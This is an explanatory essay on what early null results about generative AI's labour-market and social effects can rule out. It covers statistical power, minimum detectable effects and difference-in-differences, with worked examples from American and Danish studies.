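# What early null results about AI's societal impact can and cannot rule out

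## What is a null result, and which studies of AI have reported one?

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a generative AI chatbot that writes text and computer code on request. Since then economists have searched payroll records, household surveys and tax registers for signs that generative AI is changing employment and pay. Other researchers have looked for effects on elections and on people who talk to chatbots every day. Many of these studies have reported a null result, meaning that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

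Null results matter in public debate because forecasts of AI's effects differ so widely. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compare two in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. A report of "no effect so far" might be strong evidence against Amodei's forecast or almost none, depending on what the researchers actually found.

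### Three findings behind one headline

The weakest null result a headline can report is "no statistically significant effect." Researchers report an estimate with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. At that level, if they repeated the study many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval includes zero, the effect is not statistically significant, however wide the interval is.

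Suppose two teams each estimate how AI has changed employment in an occupation of 100,000 people. The first team's interval runs from −8% to +7%, and the second's from −0.5% to +0.4%. Both intervals include zero, so both teams have a null result. But the first team can rule out little besides a collapse of the occupation, since its interval includes a loss of 8,000 jobs and a gain of 7,000. The second team can rule out any loss above 500 jobs and any gain above 400, which lets it make the much stronger claim that any effect is no larger than half a percent.

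Even a narrow interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for a badly chosen comparison. It also usually describes an average, which would be zero if half the workplaces in an occupation grew by 5% and the other half, equally large, shrank by 5%.

Another kind of finding is "no visible change in an aggregate", where a researcher sees nothing unusual in a broad total, such as the unemployment rate. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found nothing unusual in the American occupational mix, the share of workers in each kind of job, over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers acknowledge that their method "would clearly detect if the house was burning down" but might miss a small fire on the stove. For example, if workers aged 22 to 25 held 8% of the jobs in an occupation and lost 16% of those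 jobs, total employment in the occupation would fall by only 1.3%, which a modest rise in hiring of older workers would offset.

### Difference-in-differences

To get from a trend to an effect, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Most of the labour-market studies get it from difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. Four invented unemployment rates are enough to show it:

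| Unemployment rate | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations highly exposed to AI | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Occupations barely exposed to AI | 5.0% | 5.7% |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's rise of 0.7 percentage points from the exposed group's 0.8, leaving an estimated effect of 0.1 points. Someone who looked only at the top row would blame AI for the whole 0.8-point rise, while someone who looked only at 2025 might conclude that AI protects workers, since unemployment is lower where exposure is higher. The real American figures are similar. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that unemployment since 2022 is up 0.77 points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The difference is −0.08 points, which is tiny and has the opposite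 sign from what AI-driven job loss would produce.

All of this depends on the assumption that, without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the groups changed together beforehand, and sometimes they did not. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic traced American unemployment back to 2016 and found that during the pandemic it rose far more among the less exposed workers, who more often have to do their jobs in person. So the two groups can diverge for reasons unrelated to AI.

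### Exposure and adoption

AI exposure is a score for how far AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. On a widely used scale by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. AI adoption is actual use by a worker, firm or institution, so a highly exposed occupation may have low adoption.

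There is a large gap between the tasks language models could speed up and the tasks people use them for. Anthropic compared the Eloundou scores with records of how people use its Claude models. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while the recorded use of Claude covered 33%. Claude is only one product, so the 33% figure understates the use of AI in general. Authorising drug refills for pharmacies, for example, counts as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it.

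Researchers disagree about how well exposure predicts use. The Yale team found little correlation between exposure and Claude usage, but Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, cites research in which the Eloundou scores closely matched use of Microsoft's Copilot. These findings could both be partly right, because in Anthropic's data 97% of the tasks people used Claude for were ones the scale marks as feasible, while many feasible tasks hardly appeared.

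Adoption is also hard to measure. Palagashvili (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee in *AI and the American Workforce* that the share of American firms reporting AI use jumped from 10% to 17% in November 2025 because the Census Bureau had changed its question. The bureau had previously asked whether firms used AI "in the production of goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function.

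The meaning of a null result depends on whether a study measures exposure to AI or adoption of it. Suppose 40% of the workers in an exposed occupation use AI and each of them loses 5% of their pay as a result. Average pay in the occupation falls by 2%, and a researcher who compares occupations by exposure has to detect that 2%. A researcher who compares users with non-users can look for the full 5%, but workers choose whether to use AI, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and the comparison misses any effect AI has on everyone in the occupation. The two approaches gave different results in Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment fell in exposed occupations, as in the United States, but fell no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at others.

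### Where the nulls are, and what people have built on them

The Danish study is also the clearest case of "any effect is smaller than X". Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official pay records and ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. In an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they put the limit at 1% and said the result challenged "narratives of imminent labor market transformation".

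For the United States, Anthropic found a change in unemployment among highly exposed workers that it could not distinguish from zero, and the Yale team found a stable occupational mix. Yale's analysis of 14 October 2026 still showed no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The Yale researchers read their early results as a sign that AI is behaving like a "normal technology", a thesis of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as computers did. Fortune (2026) cited the Yale work in support of Amazon's statement that its more than 30,000 recent job cuts were not about AI. The finding cannot support that statement, because the United States has roughly 160 million workers. Even if AI had taken every one of those jobs, and all of them were American,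 the national occupational mix would have changed by about 0.02 percent.

Firms' own reports are a third source. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, in *Firm Data on AI*, found that nine in ten executives saw no impact of AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The surveyed executives did expect AI to cut employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Some people cite null results like this one to calm fears of job loss, while others cite them to question whether AI delivers its promised productivity gains, as in a Fortune article on the survey.

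There is less evidence outside the labour market. Researchers who tracked AI-generated fakes around the 2024 elections found little sign that they had changed the results, and some commentators concluded that earlier warnings had been overblown. Other trials test whether chatbots harm their users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. When a short trial finds no average harm on measures like these, readers may conclude too quickly that ordinary use is safe.

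The most sweeping public claim came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and large investor in AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* that David George, a partner at the firm, called the prospect of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy". George cited four results: a working paper that found no meaningful change in total employment from AI adoption, a survey in which over 90% of firms estimated no employment impact, a Census Bureau study that called the changes modest, and the Yale analysis. George quoted none of them with a confidence interval, and all four cover the past few years, whereas the fear is mostly about the next few. They do count against the claim that mass displacement has already happened. Palagashvili used the Yale and Danish nulls to support a narrower claim, that the evidence does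 not show broad job losses from AI, and told the senators in the same testimony that federal statistics are not yet equipped to measure the changes well.

Not all the studies report null results. George acknowledged one exception, a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. More recently, *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) described what appeared to be an internal Goldman Sachs report that linked industries' AI exposure to rising unemployment outside the technology sector. The link is a correlation across American industries, with no clear way to separate AI from other causes of a weak job market, so it deserves as much suspicion as an imprecise null result.

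### How a study can miss a real effect

The simplest reason a study can miss a real effect is that its estimates are too imprecise. Anthropic roughly estimated that its method would detect an extra rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among exposed workers. Those workers' unemployment rate starts at about 3%, so the method could easily miss a rise to 3.7%. Estimates are even less precise for small groups. The household survey used in most of the American studies with null results contains few young workers in any given occupation, as Chandar notes.

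A study can also end too soon to detect an effect. The Danish pay records end in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, and firms have since had much more capable models. The SIEPR economists recall that American firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s, after the firms had retrained workers and reorganised.

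Other trends can also mask an effect of AI. A review of the research for Brookings lists other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations, such as tariffs, reliance on immigrant workers, suitability for remote work and over-hiring during the pandemic. If AI added half a percentage point to unemployment in exposed office jobs while tariffs added the same amount in unexposed factory jobs, difference-in-differences would estimate an effect of zero. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

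Researchers may also be watching the wrong indicator. Graduates who never find a first job often have no occupation in the survey data, and some stop looking for work, so they don't raise the unemployment rate of the occupation they hoped to enter. People who leave payrolls to work for themselves drop out of payroll data. Palagashvili found that solo self-employment rose 20% between 2022–2023 and 2025 in the ten occupations most exposed to AI and hardly moved in the ten least exposed, although she does not claim that AI caused the increase. Even an accurate count of jobs can miss large changes in the work. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) gives the example of radiology, where American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products but radiologists are in short supply.

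Finally, AI may have affected the comparison group too. Difference-in-differences measures only the gap between two groups, so any effect that is equal in both cancels out. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept", and Anthropic concedes that, using its method, it would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if the rise were parallel for all workers. In the invented table above, AI could have caused 0.6 points of the increase in both rows, for example through a general slowdown in hiring, and the estimated effect would still be 0.1.

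## How large an effect could the studies have missed?

Imprecision is the easiest of these problems to quantify. A study's statistical power is the probability that it finds an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Power is higher for larger effects, so researchers usually fix it at 80% and calculate the smallest true effect the study would find that often, called the minimum detectable effect.

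### Where the factor of 2.8 comes from

The minimum detectable effect depends on the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true effect by chance in sampling. If a team repeated its study many times, its estimates would form a bell curve centred on the true effect, and the standard error would measure the curve's width. When AI has no effect, 95% of the estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so researchers call an estimate statistically significant only if it is further from zero than that.

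Suppose now that AI does have an effect. For the team to find it 80% of the time, 80% of the bell curve has to lie beyond the 1.96 mark. In any bell curve, 80% of the area lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The centre, which is the true effect, must therefore sit 0.84 standard errors past the mark:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

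If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, a study would find a significant result only half the time, because half of the possible estimates would fall below the significance threshold.

*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) reports a null result from an experiment on whether higher download counts attract more people to a piece of software. The standard error was about 30,800 downloads, so the rule gives a minimum detectable effect of about 86,200, or 83% of the average number of downloads. If the higher counts had raised average downloads by half, the experiment would more likely than not have missed it.

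Some null results are even less informative. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tests what helps AI agents pool their knowledge. In one of its settings, the minimum detectable effect of a change in the agents' instructions was 0.38, on a scale where their typical error was 0.28. Even if new instructions had eliminated the error entirely, the study would have had a good chance of missing the effect. The researchers call this null result uninformative and draw no conclusion from it. Most studies of AI and jobs don't treat their weaker comparisons this carefully.

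### How many people a survey needs

For unemployment, the standard error depends heavily on how many people a survey reaches. A simple difference-in-differences study has four cells, made up of exposed and unexposed workers before and after the release of ChatGPT. If each cell is a simple random sample of 10,000 people with unemployment near 3%, the standard error of each cell's unemployment rate is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000), or 0.17 percentage points. The difference-in-differences estimate combines four such rates with independent errors, so their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up. The estimate's standard error is therefore √4, or two, times as large as that of a single rate, which is 0.34 points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 1 percentage point.

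| People in each cell | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

With 1,000 people per cell, unemployment among exposed workers would have to double, from 3% to 6%, before the study could reliably detect the change. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many people.

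Even these figures are optimistic, because people in the same occupation often lose their jobs for the same reason. When investors pull money out of technology companies, many programmers are laid off at once, so a survey of 200 programmers does not observe 200 independent events. Suppose that each group contains 50 occupations of equal size, and that each occupation's unemployment rate shifts independently between the two periods, with a standard deviation of 2 points. These shifts alone give the estimate a standard error of 0.4 points. Combined with the 0.34 from sampling, the total is 0.53, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 1 point to 1.5. Interviewing every worker in the country would reduce it only to 1.1, since the study would still be comparing 50 occupations with 50 others. Economists usually account for this by clustering their standard errors by occupation. A team that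 skips this step will report an interval that is too narrow, making its null result look more informative than it is.

### What Anthropic's study could detect

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) puts its own detection limit close to the middle row of the table. Its measure, called observed exposure, starts from O*NET, a database that lists the tasks of about 800 American occupations. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and if people use Claude for it at work often enough. Uses in which Claude does the task by itself get full weight, and uses in which it assists a person get half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

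Government projections give the observed exposure measure some outside support. For every 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, its projected growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. Theoretical exposure alone shows no such relationship.

Massenkoff and McCrory's null result on unemployment comes from comparing the most exposed quarter of workers with those whose exposure score is zero. To test it, they varied the cutoff for "exposed" from the median to the 95th percentile, looked at workers aged 22 to 25 separately, and replaced the survey answers with records of unemployment insurance claims. They found no clear effect in any of these checks. The checks make it less likely that the null depends on one arbitrary definition, but they do little to make the estimate more precise. Raising the cutoff to the 95th percentile makes it less precise, because far fewer workers then count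 as exposed.

The two economists derived their rough limit of 1 percentage point from their confidence interval. If they meant the smallest estimate that would be statistically significant, they would miss a true rise of 1 point half the time, and the minimum detectable effect at 80% power would be about 1.4 points. A quarter of America's roughly 160 million workers is 40 million, so even a 1-point rise in unemployment among them would put about 400,000 more people out of work. The national unemployment rate would rise by only a quarter of a point.

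The study could hardly have missed a much larger shock. Massenkoff and McCrory describe a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3% to 6%, just as overall American unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% between 2007 and 2009. A three-point rise is about six standard errors even on the less favourable reading of their limit. In their more extreme case, every worker in the most exposed tenth is laid off, which would raise unemployment to 43% in the exposed quarter and 13% nationally. Such a rise would be obvious without difference-in-differences. The study therefore rules out a shock on the scale of Amodei's forecast by early 2026, but the first several hundred thousand job losses of such a shock could have occurred undetected.

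The same limit applies to the SIEPR comparison, which found a difference of −0.08 points between the most and least exposed workers. If that estimate is about as precise as Anthropic's, on the favourable reading, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.6 points, which is too wide to treat the result as a precise zero.

### Young workers and small samples

Many economists expect AI to affect people early in their careers first, and the surveys are weakest for this group. Atkinson and Yamco used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey of around 100,000 people, in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They divided workers into two age bands and three levels of exposure. Some of the six groups were so small that their monthly figures fluctuated widely, so they averaged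 each series over 12 months.

Averaging reduces the noise but makes changes show up more slowly. If hiring of young workers dropped suddenly, a 12-month average would show only half of the drop after six months. A year of data also contains less than twelve times as much information as one month, because the survey interviews the same households for several months in a row.

Atkinson and Yamco found that among workers aged 20 to 24, the share of employment in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. It fell because fewer young people were moving into these jobs from outside the labour force, not because of layoffs. They calculate that if the whole decline had turned into unemployment, it would have added only 0.1 percentage points to the national rate, or about 160,000 people. Even if all of them belonged to Massenkoff and McCrory's exposed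 quarter, unemployment in that group would have risen by 0.4 points, well under the detection limit. The null result on unemployment is therefore compatible with this nationwide decline, and with a larger one, such as the 19% employment shortfall for young workers in exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report from payroll data.

A more recent null result concerns new graduates directly. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the same household survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who are no longer enrolled, up to August 2026. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They argue that summer 2026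 may be the first in which firms used AI widely enough for an effect on graduates to show.

Unemployment among recent college graduates did not stand out in 2026. The rate was 7.3%, compared with 6.3% in summer 2022 and 7.8% in summer 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It also did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or people of the same age without a degree. Fairlie and Wu also counted the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, whom official statistics do not count as unemployed. Including them added almost two percentage points to the rate, but 2026 still did not stand out. However, Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

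This rough calculation assumes that the survey reaches 1,000 such graduates a month, about 1% of its sample, and treats a summer's interviews as 3,000 separate people. At an unemployment rate of 7.3%, the standard error for one summer is about 0.47 points. Comparing 2026 with the four previous summers combined gives a standard error of 0.53 points and a minimum detectable effect of 1.5 points. Adding a comparison group of the same size raises the minimum detectable effect to 2.1 points. The true figures are probably larger, because many of the 3,000 would be the same people interviewed in successive months.

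On these assumptions, the one-point rise between the summers of 2022 and 2026 has a 95% interval from −0.3 to +2.3 points, which is consistent with either no change or a serious deterioration. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that graduate unemployment in 2026 might be the highest in years. The 2026 rate was half a point below the 2024 rate, but that gap is smaller than its standard error (about 0.7), so this comparison is uncertain too. The null result does rule out a doubling of graduate unemployment.

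An average over all graduates also dilutes any effect that falls on only some of them. If AI raised unemployment by 3 percentage points among the half of graduates who were heading for exposed occupations, the average would rise by 1.5 points, which is about the smallest rise Fairlie and Wu could detect according to the calculation.

### When a weak study does find something

Low power also distorts positive findings. The earlier study with 10,000 people per cell had a standard error of 0.34 points, so an estimate must exceed 0.67 points to be significant. If AI has truly raised unemployment among exposed workers by 0.5 points, the estimate will be significant only when chance pushes it well above the truth, which happens about 31% of the time. Those significant estimates average 0.89 points, almost 80% too high.

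With 1,000 people per cell, the threshold for significance rises to 2.1 points, so every significant estimate is more than four times the size of the true effect. About one in ten of these estimates also has the wrong sign, which would lead the team to announce that AI had reduced unemployment. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It comes from selection, because the estimates are right on average but journals and newspapers give more attention to the significant ones.

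This applies to one finding by Massenkoff and McCrory. They measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started a new job in exposed and unexposed occupations. The rate stayed at about 2% a month in the unexposed occupations. It fell in the exposed ones, with an average decline of 14% relative to 2022 over the period since ChatGPT's release. They describe the decline as "just barely statistically significant", and they saw no such decline among workers over 25.

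A barely significant decline of 14% is about 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the standard error must be about 7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no decline to a decline of about 28%. If the true decline were 7%, a study this precise would detect it only about one time in six, and the estimated decline in those cases would always be roughly 14% or more. The finding also came after several other tests. A team that runs five independent tests with no real effect in any of them has a 23% chance of at least one significant result.

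On the other hand, Massenkoff and McCrory looked at hiring because earlier payroll research had pointed to a slowdown, not because they were searching for any effect they could report. They also published their null result on unemployment. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, also found larger declines in job-finding and job-switching among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among others. It is therefore more believable that hiring fell than that it fell by 14%. Even if the decline is real, it need not mean lasting harm, because the young people affected may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

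### Testing for a small effect directly

Researchers who want to claim that an effect is small can use an equivalence test instead of relying on a failure to find a large one. They first choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider negligible in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one of whether the effect could be as high as the upper limit of the margin and one of whether it could be as low as the lower limit. If they can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely within the margin.

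Suppose a study estimates that unemployment rose by 0.1 percentage points, and an equivalence test uses a margin of 1 point either way. With 10,000 people per cell, the 90% interval runs from −0.5 to +0.7, which is within the margin, so the study passes. With 1,000 per cell, the interval runs from −1.7 to +1.9, and the study fails. An ordinary significance test would report "no significant effect" in both cases. Failing the equivalence test means the data can't show whether the effect is within the margin, so it isn't evidence that the effect is large.

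Setting the margin requires a judgement about how large an effect matters, which statistics can't provide. A one-point rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers may be negligible to someone asking whether society is collapsing, but not to a minister responsible for 400,000 more unemployed people. Researchers should also fix the margin in advance, because a team that chooses it after seeing the confidence interval can always find one that passes. The Danish finding that average effects on earnings are no larger than 2% is a limit read from the confidence interval. That is good evidence, but readers must still decide whether 2% is small.

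An equivalence test uses the data a team collected, while the minimum detectable effect describes only the design. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of whether peer reviewers favour some groups when judging borderline papers, distinguishes the two unusually carefully. It describes its minimum detectable effects as "what the design could detect or bound, not what the data have excluded". With a standard error of 0.34, an estimate of +0.5 points gives a 95% interval that reaches almost 1.2, so the data are compatible with an effect larger than the minimum detectable one. If the estimate is −0.5, the interval stops below +0.2, and the data exclude some positive effects much smaller than the minimum detectable one.

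### How far a null result should move belief

Power also determines how much a null result should change anyone's mind. Someone might think it equally likely that AI has raised unemployment by some specified amount and that it has had no effect. If 1,000 studies with 80% power were run in a world with the effect, 200 would miss it. If 1,000 were run in a world without it, 950 would correctly report a null and 50 would find an effect that isn't there. Of the 1,150 nulls, 200 come from the world with the effect, so a null should lower the person's belief in the effect from 50% to about 17%. If the studies had only 20% power, 800 nulls would come from the world with the effect and 950 from the world without it, so a null should lower that belief only to about 46%.

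A study is more likely to detect a large effect than a small one, so a null result can nearly rule out a large effect while barely changing the probability of a small one. In the study with 10,000 people per cell, a null result lowers a 50% belief in a three-point rise to practically zero, in a one-point rise to about 15%, and in a half-point rise to only 42%.

How sure someone should be of an effect after a null result also depends on how sure they were before. Someone who began 90% sure of an effect would still be 65% sure after a null from a study with 80% power. People who disagreed strongly about AI and jobs in 2022 can therefore update correctly on the same null and still disagree.

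This calculation uses only the label "null" and ignores the estimate. Suppose the true effect is either a rise of exactly 1 point or zero, with each considered equally likely, and the standard error is again 0.34. Estimates of zero and 0.6 points could both be accurately reported as "no significant effect", since both fall short of 0.67. But an estimate of zero should lower belief in the rise from 50% to about 1%, while an estimate of 0.6 should *raise* it to about 70%, because 0.6 is closer to 1 than to 0.

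Weak nulls can add up, but slowly. It takes about nine independent nulls with 20% power to shift belief as much as one with 80% power. The American studies are not independent, because Massenkoff and McCrory, Atkinson and Yamco, Fairlie and Wu, and the Yale team all relied on the Current Population Survey. If the survey reached too few unemployed young programmers in a given year, every analysis covering that year would understate their difficulties. The positive findings on hiring overlap too, since Ahn and Carollo also used the survey.

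## Does comparing AI users with non-users capture the whole effect?

The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard measures who uses AI instead of inferring use from occupations, and it does not rely on the American household survey. It provides the most precise null result on pay so far. How much it rules out depends on whether AI also affects people and workplaces that don't use it.

### How the Danish study works

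In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 people to take a survey, using a digital mailbox through which Statistics Denmark can reach every Dane. The invitees worked in 11 occupations where the two economists expected AI to have its earliest and strongest effects, including software development, marketing, accounting, teaching and office work. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the survey, and the economists linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024.

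Only about a fifth of those invited took part, so AI enthusiasts might have been overrepresented. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes drew more people, but chatbot use hardly differed between the prize groups, which suggests reluctant respondents are much like the rest.

The comparison group consists of workers who have never used a chatbot at work and whose employers don't encourage it. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than this group after adjusting for occupation, age, gender and experience, and users without encouragement earned 4% more. Both premiums existed before ChatGPT, so the 2024 figures alone can't show that AI caused them. After November 2022, neither gap widened or narrowed. The month-by-month estimates rule out changes in earnings above 3%, and estimates that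 pool the months of each year rule out changes above 2%. The null result also holds for people who use chatbots daily and for people who say they save more than an hour on each day of use.

The 2% limit relies on a correction that could hide a gradual effect. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than other people's before ChatGPT, so the pooled estimates subtract a straight-line trend for users. Humlum and Vestergaard fit that trend to the whole period, including the two years after the launch, so it also removes part of any AI effect that grows slowly. Their charts begin in January 2021. If the records do too, and AI's effect on pay rose steadily from zero in November 2022 to 3% in December 2024, the pooled estimate for 2024 would be only about 1.4%. They acknowledge the problem for job switching, where the correction helps shrink an effect of about 4% to 1.3%. The safer limit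 for a gradual effect on pay is therefore 3%.

The 2025 version of the study put the limit at 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard do not explain the change, but they altered the design. The earlier version used records up to June 2024, compared users with all non-users, and produced one estimate for the whole period after ChatGPT. The newer version adds six months of data, excludes non-users at workplaces that encourage AI use, and estimates 2023 and 2024 separately. A smaller comparison group and fewer months per estimate both tend to widen a confidence interval. The limit on the month-by-month estimates also rose, from 2% to 3%. The new comparison is cleaner because it leaves out non-users who could be affected by their colleagues' use of AI. The wider interval is not a sign that an effect has begun to appear.

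### What did change

Chatbots changed what people do at work. About 8% of users whose employers had taken no initiative on AI reported entirely new tasks because of chatbots, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot or offered training. About 35% of the new AI tasks involved checking AI output or making sure its use complied with rules. Some people who don't use AI also had new work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of chatbots, much of it monitoring and responding to students' use of them.

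Users also changed occupation more often. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the amount they worked in their latest occupation rose relative to non-users by about 4% of a full-time job. The moves were mostly into IT support and office work, which require no licence. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that this result shows their method can detect an effect when there is one. Causation may run in either direction, though, since chatbots could help people enter a new occupation, or people new to an occupation could find chatbots especially useful.

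The earnings of users who switched jobs grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change jobs for better pay, so AI need not have caused the whole difference. Even if it had, average pay would rise by only about 0.5% (4% of a full-time job multiplied by 12%), which is well within the study's limits.

### How large an effect was there to find?

A null result on pay is informative only if AI could plausibly have changed pay by more than the study's limit. In the 2025 version, users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard also asked users whether chatbots had affected their earnings. Those who saved more time reported only slightly larger gains in pay, which implied that 3–7% of the time saved turned into earnings, a share economists call the pass-through. Multiplying 2.8% by 3–7% gives an expected effect on pay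 of about 0.1–0.2%, or between 35 and 80 kroner for someone earning 40,000 kroner a month.

The study could not have detected an effect as small as 0.2%. If the 95% interval extends 2% either side of zero, the standard error is about 1% and the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8%. Detecting an effect of 0.2% would require a standard error 14 times smaller, which would take roughly 200 times as many respondents, or five million people, more than the Danish workforce.

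The pass-through rate is itself uncertain because it comes from workers' own reports. Humlum and Vestergaard warn in a footnote that their estimates from official records are too imprecise to detect pass-through of this size. They also cite earlier research from Sweden, which found that 10% of productivity gains specific to a firm, and 26% of those specific to a worker, reached pay. The table applies each rate to the 2.8% saving:

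| Share of the gain that reaches pay | Implied rise in users' pay |
|---|---|
| 3–7% (Danish workers' reports) | 0.1–0.2% |
| 10% (Swedish estimate, gains specific to a firm) | 0.3% |
| 26% (Swedish estimate, gains specific to a worker) | 0.7% |
| 100% (a perfectly competitive labour market) | 2.8% |

Only the last row exceeds the 2% limit. The null result on pay therefore counts against the textbook case in which workers receive the full value of what they produce. It is consistent with both a useless chatbot and one that saves as much time as its users say.

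The null result on employment is more informative. Total hours changed no differently at workplaces that encourage chatbots than elsewhere, and the estimates rule out effects above 2%. In the 2025 version, 83% of workers used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where they did not. The average user saved around 2–4% of working time. If encouraged users saved 4% and the others 2%, and every employer cut hours by the full amount saved, hours would fall by 3.3% at encouraging workplaces and 0.9% at the rest. The gap of 2.4 points would be just outside the limit. Employers had little reason to cut that much, because 85% of the users who saved time spent some of it on other tasks. But the result does rule out a forecast that firms adopting chatbots would quickly shed a tenth of their staff, at least up to the end of 2024.

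### Effects that reach non-users

All these limits apply to the gap between users and non-users, so they leave out any effect AI had on both groups. AI could affect even people who don't use it. An accounting firm that works faster with AI can lower its prices and take clients from its rivals. Clients might ask a chatbot instead of hiring an accountant. A worker who loses a job at one firm might compete for jobs at another, holding down pay there.

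If AI cuts employment by 3% in exposed jobs and by 2% elsewhere, difference-in-differences gives an effect of only 1%. The same subtraction applies to workplaces. In these invented cases, adopting workplaces employ half of all workers:

| Change at adopting workplaces | Change at other workplaces | Estimated effect | Actual average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | −2% | −1% | −2.5% |
| −2% | −2% | 0% | −2% |
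| +2% | −2% | +4% | 0% |

The last row could arise if firms that adopted AI took customers and staff from firms that didn't. An economist who looked only at the estimated effect would conclude that AI creates jobs, when it had only moved them between firms.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the spillovers are small. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use fared about the same as non-users elsewhere, which suggests that their colleagues' chatbot use did not harm them. The 11 occupations also kept a stable share of all hours worked in Denmark, at about 20%. This share would reveal a collapse in their hours but not a modest decline, since a 2% loss of hours in all 11 would reduce it only to 19.7%. It also would not show effects that AI had across the whole economy.

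A further argument comes from a model of the labour market in which adopting firms affect other firms only by changing how much they produce or how many people they employ. If neither changes, other firms should see little effect. On the most pessimistic reading of the data, the 43% of workplaces that encourage chatbots would have shed 2% of their workers, and other workplaces would absorb an inflow of 0.43 × 2%, or 0.86%. If the demand elasticity is 3, meaning that a 1% price cut raises a firm's sales by 3%, this inflow would lower pay at those other workplaces by 0.86/3, or about 0.3%.

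However, the model assumes that everyone who leaves one firm finds work at another, so it can put a limit on the effect on pay but not on the total number of jobs lost. It also assumes that chatbots matter only when workers use them on the job, which leaves out clients who draft a contract with ChatGPT instead of calling a lawyer. Something similar has happened in freelance work, where demand for easily replaced services, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50% on online platforms after ChatGPT's release, according to research cited in the 2025 version of the study.

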